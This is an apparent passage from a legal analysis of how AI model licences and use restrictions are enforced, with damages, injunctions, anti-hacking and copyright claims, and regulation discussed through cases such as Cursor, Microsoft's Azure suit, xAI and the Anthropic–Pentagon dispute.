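Two disputes in March 2026 began when outsiders noticed that a product did not credit the model it was built on. In the first, Cursor, an American maker of a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A developer found an identifier that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor confirmed that this was the base. The K2.5 licence, like K2's, requires products above a certain revenue to display the model's name, and Cursor's revenue was well above that level. Moonshot then announced that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. If that arrangement replaced the public licence, Cursor may never have been in breach. Cursor acknowledged that it should have credited Kimi from the start.

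Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 in the same month. Users saw from the model's configuration file that it was built on DeepSeek V3, and complained that DeepSeek's licence notice was missing. Rakuten added the notice. The MIT licence requires little else, so this gave DeepSeek almost everything it could have asked for. Copies already downloaded still lacked the notice.

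Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek appears to have sued. Both disputes concerned credit, which a company can add in a day at almost no cost, and both users had published enough for strangers to identify the original model. Moonshot would have found it harder to collect unpaid fees from Cursor through public criticism, which would not have worked at all against a company that kept its use of the model secret.

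## What a licensor can win, and other means of enforcement

Public criticism was enough to make Rakuten add a missing notice. When a user ignores complaints, the licensor has to ask a court for compensation for its loss, a sum fixed by statute or by the contract, or an order to stop. Even if Tarn won on agreement, pre-emption and the meaning of its clause, the judgment might not cover its lawyers' fees.

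### Damages for breach of contract

Courts in the United States and England normally award expectation damages for breach of contract, which is the money that would put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The claimant must prove its loss with reasonable certainty, and cannot recover a loss the other side had no reason to foresee when they made the contract. Courts do not add damages to punish a deliberate breach.

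Damages based on the unpaid licence fee suit a non-commercial clause if the developer also sells commercial licences. They do not suit a ban on disinformation, because no developer sells permission to deceive voters. The voters who are harmed also have no contract with the user.

X had a similar problem in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the scraping case in which Judge Alsup held that copyright law displaced many of the claims. He rejected the contract claim about Bright Data's access to the site for a separate reason. According to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*, X had not alleged any damage from the access, and Alsup wrote, quoting earlier cases, that under California law a "breach of contract without damage is not actionable".

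New York and English courts are less strict and award nominal damages, often a single dollar or pound, to a claimant who proves a breach but no loss. That may be enough for a developer who mainly wants a ruling that its clause is valid.

### Two breaches of the same licence

Suppose Tarn published a price of $20,000 a year for commercial use of Tarn-1, payable in advance. The start-up pays nothing and runs its customer service on the model for two years. Tarn can claim two fees, or $40,000. California law adds simple interest, normally at 10% a year, to a contract debt whose amount is certain. At the end of the second year the first fee is two years late and the second is one year late, which adds $4,000 and $2,000 and brings the total to $46,000.

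The start-up could reply that it would have switched to a free model if Tarn had asked for payment. The strength of this reply depends on what the start-up promised. If it promised only not to use the model commercially, it could have kept that promise by using another model and paying Tarn nothing, so Tarn has to persuade the court that it lost a sale. If it promised to pay $20,000 for any year of commercial use, keeping the promise means paying that sum. A promise to pay also has the best chance of surviving pre-emption.

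English courts can sometimes award the fee the two sides would have negotiated for permission. In *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited such awards to breaches of a right that is itself a valuable asset, such as intellectual property or confidential information. Tarn might not qualify if only the contract protects its weights.

Suppose a political consultant pays the $20,000 and uses Tarn-1 once, to write false reports that a town's water is unsafe. The town spends $75,000 on tests and reassuring residents. Tarn has received its whole fee, so its expectation damages are zero, even though the harm is larger than the start-up's unpaid bill. The town has no contract with the consultant, so it would need a legal claim of its own to recover its costs.

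Tarn could claim smaller losses. If its engineers spent $5,000 worth of time tracing the reports, it might recover that sum, though the consultant would argue that Tarn was paying the engineers' salaries anyway. To recover for customers who left after reading about the reports, Tarn would have to show that they left for that reason.

### Statutory damages for copyright infringement

Under US copyright law, an owner can claim either its actual loss and the infringer's profits or statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

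The range applies to each work infringed, however many copies the infringer made. The laboratory would therefore face one award for its 30 extra machines, and the start-up would face one for its two years of use. Unless the start-up infringed wilfully, Tarn could receive at most $30,000 from it in statutory damages, which is less than the unpaid fees.

An owner generally cannot claim statutory damages or legal fees unless it registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing it. Legal fees can matter more than the damages, as they did when the Los Angeles sheriff's department copied Wall Data's software. To be able to claim either, Tarn would have to register Tarn-1 around the time of release and identify the parts a person wrote. If the Copyright Office accepted only the accompanying code, Tarn could claim statutory damages from someone who copied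 the code, but not from someone who took only the weights.

| Claim | Start-up: two years of unpaid commercial use | Consultant: one harmful use after paying the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | $40,000 plus interest, if the start-up promised to pay or Tarn proves a lost sale | Nothing in California, or nominal damages in New York |
| Copyright, actual loss | Lost fees, plus profits that come from the infringement | Probably no infringement |
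| Copyright, statutory damages | $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if wilful | Probably no infringement |

The copyright figures apply only if the weights are protected by copyright, Tarn registered them in time and the research limit is a condition of the licence. The consultant probably did not infringe, because the ban on disinformation concerns what he did with the model's answers.

EU law has no equivalent of American statutory damages. Courts there can award a lump sum based on the royalty the infringer should have paid, which helps the licensor little if the work was free. The Cologne court valued non-commercial use of the German photographer's picture at zero.

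### Orders to stop

An injunction can be more useful than damages against harmful conduct, because anyone who disobeys it risks a fine or prison for contempt of court. US courts do not grant one automatically to a claimant who proves its case. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute, the Supreme Court required the claimant to show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. Federal appeals courts have since applied this test to copyright, so the presumption of irreparable harm that once made infringement claims attractive to companies like Sun has largely gone.

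Money is probably an adequate remedy in the start-up's case, since Tarn has a published price. The drone manufacturer's conduct is much harder to put a price on, which supports an injunction, but Tarn would also have to show that it was itself being injured. The Ninth Circuit was unsympathetic to a comparable argument in August 2026, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's shopping agent might not choose the best price or product for customers, but the judges thought this evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

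English law is more helpful to licensors. Since *Doherty v Allman* (1878), courts have usually been willing to hold someone to a clear promise not to do something without asking whether the breach causes loss. A ban on weapons targeting is such a promise, so an English court could order a licensee to obey it even though Tarn could not claim substantial damages.

An injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it. It does not bind a stranger who already has a copy of the model, so it cannot undo the release of the weights.

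### Ending the licence

A user who breaks only a covenant still has permission to copy the model, but a serious breach usually entitles the licensor to end the licence. If copyright protects the weights, any copy the user makes afterwards may be infringement, including any copy loaded into memory to run the model. Tarn could therefore end the consultant's licence and sue for infringement if he kept using Tarn-1, although the false reports themselves were only a breach of contract. He could still argue that he owned his copy and needed no permission to run it.

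Termination has a more immediate effect if the user depends on a continuing supply. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Fastcase ended its agreement with Alexi after Alexi denied any breach and refused to stop. Alexi then had to go to court to get its access back. The provider of a hosted model has the same advantage, because a customer who objects has to sue while cut off. Open-weight developers lose that advantage when they publish the weights.

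### Sums fixed in advance

A licence can set the amount a user must pay for a breach, so that the licensor does not have to prove its loss later. US courts enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely harm, but not if it is a penalty meant to coerce the user into complying. California law presumes that an agreed sum is valid in a business contract, but is much stricter about one in a consumer contract.

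X's November 2024 terms set damages of $15,000 for each million posts that someone accesses beyond a daily limit. This suits scraping because the sum rises with the number of posts. A licence that charged $500,000 for any breach, whether the user picked military targets or left out a copyright notice, would look like a penalty. Even a carefully graded sum for disinformation may fail in American courts, because a judge may find that the developer lost nothing from the user's conduct.

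English courts ask whether a sum payable for breach is out of proportion to any legitimate interest the clause protects, and that interest can go beyond compensation. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had not lost £85, but it had an interest in making drivers leave on time. The developer of a free model could similarly claim an interest in preventing its use for fraud. German law allows contractual penalties, but courts review them for fairness when they appear in standard terms.

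A price for doing something permitted is not a penalty. Tarn could charge $400 a year for each machine above 50, and the laboratory would then owe $12,000 a year for its 30 extra machines as the price of a larger licence.

### Claims about access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking statute, lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation. According to Cooley, the company must show that the defendant intentionally either accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorised access, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in one year.

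In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the statute when he searched a licence plate database in return for money. His job entitled him to use the database, so his reason for searching it did not matter. A registered customer who uses a hosted model for fraud is in much the same position. If the provider closes the account and the customer gets back in with another person's credentials, the customer is easier to sue.

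The CFAA became harder to use against the makers of AI agents in 2026. Amazon sued Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser, which could shop from a customer's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant breached its terms by not identifying itself as an AI agent. In March a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant worked through the customer's own computer and Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

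The court distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It also left open claims in contract and tort, and the possibility of a different result for a more independent agent. An AI provider would therefore have a weak CFAA case against the maker of a tool that runs on customers' machines and uses their accounts, but a stronger one against a company that sent requests from its own servers through accounts it was not entitled to use. The CFAA is of little use to an open-weight developer, because a person running a downloaded model does not access the developer's computers.

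The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the statute behind Meta's takedown notices, also forbids bypassing a technical control on access to a copyrighted work, or selling tools to do so. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation without proof of loss. Blizzard lost its main copyright claim over the *World of Warcraft* bot but won a claim under this part of the DMCA. The Ninth Circuit held that Blizzard's bot-detection program controlled access to the game's copyrighted live world, and that MDY had sold a tool that evaded the program.

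An AI provider would have to identify the copyrighted work that its safeguard protects. A safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions controls the model's output, which copyright probably does not protect. A log-in system that protects the provider's own code is more likely to meet this requirement.

In 2024, researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harms asked for an exemption from the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls. The US Copyright Office recommended refusing it, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban, so an exemption would not solve them. The Office was not deciding a lawsuit, but its reasoning suggests that a provider who objects to someone bypassing a model's safeguards will often have no DMCA claim and will have to rely on its terms or close the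 account.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen credentials

Microsoft sued people under several of these statutes for abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. It filed in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It alleged that the defendants had used stolen customer credentials to enter the service and produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

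Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) relied on the CFAA, the DMCA, trademark law and the federal racketeering statute. It also included state-law claims for trespass to Microsoft's computers and interference with contract, but none for breach of contract. That omission is understandable because the defendants had gained access through other people's accounts, and Microsoft would have had to prove that they had agreed to its terms.

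The complaint also covered three users who had entered the service unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms, so the case against them did not depend on any use restriction. A provider could not bring the same case against a paying customer who made the same images through their own account.

The court authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. It also granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, as reported in The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says this cut off the group's revenue. No damages award seems to have been reported. Judges often grant such emergency orders before the defendants have answered, so the orders are weak precedents on what the statutes mean. Microsoft also prepared to refer the matter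 to prosecutors and dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

### Account closures and the first suit against a user

Closing accounts remains the usual response to a breach. It takes effect at once and requires no proof of loss, but the user can open another account, as Anthropic alleged the Chinese distillers did. Monitoring for misuse may also require a provider to read confidential conversations.

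Providers do not try to enforce every term. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered medical, financial and legal questions even where the provider's terms forbade using the models for professional advice. A user who was sued over such a clause could argue that the provider had never treated it as a real limit.

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought money or an injunction for a breach of its use terms, but that finding is now out of date. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who it said had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this is thought to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over what its system produced. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, in its complaint xAI accuses him of "repeated, deliberate,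 and unconscionable violations" of the terms and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

That description of Grok also helps xAI when it is the defendant. According to Quartz (2026), three teenagers in Tennessee have sued xAI over sexual images that someone allegedly made with an app using its technology, and a British member of parliament has sued it in the High Court over sexual deepfakes of her. xAI therefore has a reason to sue a user even if it never collects any money, because the suit supports its argument that users are responsible for what they make.

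The man could challenge xAI's terms on the same ground as Austin Skaggs. In August 2026 a judge released Skaggs from part of the terms because Grok's sign-up notice was too faint. The outcome would depend on which screens the man saw and whether he knew of the terms. Even if xAI wins, the case will be a poor guide to disputes over non-commercial clauses or bans on competing, because the alleged conduct is a serious crime regardless of the terms.

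### San Francisco's action against image sites

Public authorities can act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited websites that invited people to create nude images of women and girls without their consent, bringing claims under state and federal law (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). Henderson and Lemley note that the complaint described how people had modified open models for this purpose. The licences of the best-known open image models had banned such uses, but no developer had sued to enforce them.

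The city asked for an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. It did not have to show that it had lost money or that the websites' owners had accepted anyone's terms. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, partly because some domain name registrars had cooperated. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

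Chiu later said that the city had served eight defendants, that two had settled and that 11 sites had closed, at least in California. He expected default judgments against at least three others (Indicator, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The city was still trying to serve one more.

### Why developers seldom sue

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost, the most obvious explanation, is the main one, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies and lawyers might take the most serious cases for free. They think the uncertain legal basis for the terms is the likelier reason. Microsoft's choice of claims is consistent with that view, although it had no obvious contract with the people it sued.

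Whether to sue depends on the likely recovery as well as the cost. *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (ProMarket, 2026) argues that media companies do not sue small AI firms for copyright infringement because a sensible legal department will not spend years pursuing a company that would go bankrupt if it lost. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer considering a suit against an anonymous fraudster who misused its model. If the defendant is abroad, the developer may also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which SAS failed to do in England.

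A lawsuit would also let the defendant ask for records of the developer's own conduct, including which other breaches it had tolerated, how well its safeguards worked and how it had collected its training data. Suing researchers or small businesses could make other customers wary of the product.

Some developers have turned to governments instead. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* noted that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of breaching its terms, not of anything definitely illegal, and that Anthropic called for a coordinated response from government and industry.

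Licence terms can also influence users without a court ruling. A company with a legal department will often obey a clause that may be unenforceable, because a commercial licence or another model costs less than a lawsuit. If a developer sued and a court held the clause unenforceable, the judgment could lead other users to stop complying.

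## Laws and public bodies that rely on licence terms or refuse them

### California's duty to revoke

Lawmakers have begun to use AI licences to reach people they would struggle to regulate directly. The *California AI Transparency Act* took effect on 2 August 2026, after an October 2025 amendment delayed it by seven months. It covers image, video and audio generators that are open to the public in California and have more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text generators, so it does not apply to Tarn-1.

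Providers must put a hidden marker in whatever their systems create, identifying the system and the date. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marker working. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a provider that revoked ten days late could owe $50,000. Only public authorities can sue. SB 1000, a bill before the legislature in August, proposed to cut the 96 hours to 72 and to drop the million-user threshold.

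Revocation is less effective once a licensee has its own copy of the weights. Suppose Tarn also published the weights of a popular image generator, and a design company removed the marker from its copy. Tarn could end the company's licence, but if the weights are not protected by copyright, the company could keep running them. The act separately requires the company to stop, and the state can ask a court to enforce that duty.

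That duty applies only to licensees. If the design company posted its altered version online, people who downloaded it without seeing Tarn's terms might not be licensees, and Tarn would have no licence to revoke. From 1 January 2027 the act will also bar sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering systems that do not add the marker. That should do more to limit such copies, because a site can take them down.

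The act also fits badly with permissive licences. Apache 2.0 grants irrevocable permission and does not require anyone to preserve a marker, so a provider covered by the act would have to add terms to the licence.

### Licence terms under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the model's licence and any acceptable-use policy. Developers must also give similar information to companies that build products on the model. The Act does not specify which uses developers must forbid, and documenting a ban does not make it binding on users.

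Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Neither exemption covers models with "systemic risk", as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which excludes many of the largest open-weight models from the exemptions, whatever their licence.

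In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify for the exemption. According to a summary on LexBlog, the licence must let people obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, adapt it and redistribute it. A developer therefore loses the exemption by including a non-commercial or research-only clause, or a threshold like Llama 4's limit of 700 million users. The developer must not make money from the model either. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this rules out dual licensing, where a developer offers the same model under a free and a paid licence. Tarn would lose the exemption because of its research limit, and selling commercial licences would not restore it.

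The Commission is more tolerant of safety measures. A developer may verify users' identity before a download. The guidelines also appear to allow narrow, proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model for weapons targeting could qualify. OpenRAIL-M's ban on disparaging others would be much harder to justify, and a ban on training competing models has nothing to do with safety.

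A licence can also affect who has to comply with the Act. Suppose Tarn supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. Freshfields explains that Tarn would generally count as the model's provider under the Act. If Tarn had clearly excluded use in the EU, the Brazilian company would be the provider instead. Excluding the EU can therefore protect a developer from regulatory duties even if the developer could never enforce the exclusion against the company in court.

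### Selling to the US government

A government that buys software can insist on its own terms. Contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many US agencies, usually include the vendor's standard commercial licence, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. But a long-standing GSA clause removes terms that agencies cannot accept, such as automatic renewal or a promise to cover the vendor's legal losses. It also stops a vendor from suspending the service on its own judgement, which is the remedy hosted providers use most. A vendor that thinks an agency has broken the licence has to keep performing the contract while it pursues a claim.

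Courts offer little more help to a developer trying to enforce a ban on harmful uses. A copyright owner can sue the federal government only for money, in the Court of Federal Claims, where Bitmanagement sued over the Navy's installations. The same rule protects contractors who copy a work for the government with its consent. If the drone manufacturer copied Tarn's weights for the US Army on those terms, Tarn could not get an injunction under copyright law even if copyright protected the weights. A contract claim against the government also generally leads to money rather than an order to stop.

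In March 2026 the GSA proposed an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required vendors to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that the clause would also override a vendor's own terms on AI, including those the government had already accepted. A vendor's acceptable-use policy could therefore have bound all its customers except federal agencies.

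The GSA published a new draft, still only a proposal, on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as pulling back from the sweeping licence, and notes that the government would have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating for cause. Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered, on 9 January 2026, that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

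### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That order conflicted with Anthropic's terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

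Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

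Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto", and that a company in open conflict with its customer might disable or alter the model during an operation. It also cited an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in one operation, and an offer that would have required officials to call the company for an exception to a restriction. By the summer the Pentagon had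 stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond first. Section 3252 was aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

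Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. An agency planning an operation needs to know beforehand that its software will be available. Anthropic answered that its two restrictions were fixed and known in advance, but the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

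The challenge to the second designation, which was made under a 2018 procurement law, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage by any person, not only an adversary. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas wrote that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had exceeded neither the statute nor the Constitution. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

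On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although Lin struck down the other designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her ruling.

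### What the two restrictions were worth

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced its restrictions against the Pentagon. Enforcement would have been very difficult. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. Even if Anthropic had learned of a breach, it would have faced the same limits on suing the government as any other vendor.

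The Pentagon nevertheless fought hard to remove the restrictions. One likely reason is that a contract can restrain a cautious user without a lawsuit. A lawyer reviewing a surveillance project would have had to point out the ban, and the Pentagon would then have had to drop the project or ask Anthropic for an exception.

Anthropic's bargaining power came from its ability to refuse a new contract, and it was limited because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer of open-weight models would have had even less power, since the military could have downloaded the model without signing anything, as Chinese military researchers may have done with Llama.

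An ordinary business that dislikes a use restriction can negotiate or buy from someone else. The Pentagon could also keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence contracts. If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that insists on such restrictions may have to weigh the loss of that work, even if its terms are valid.
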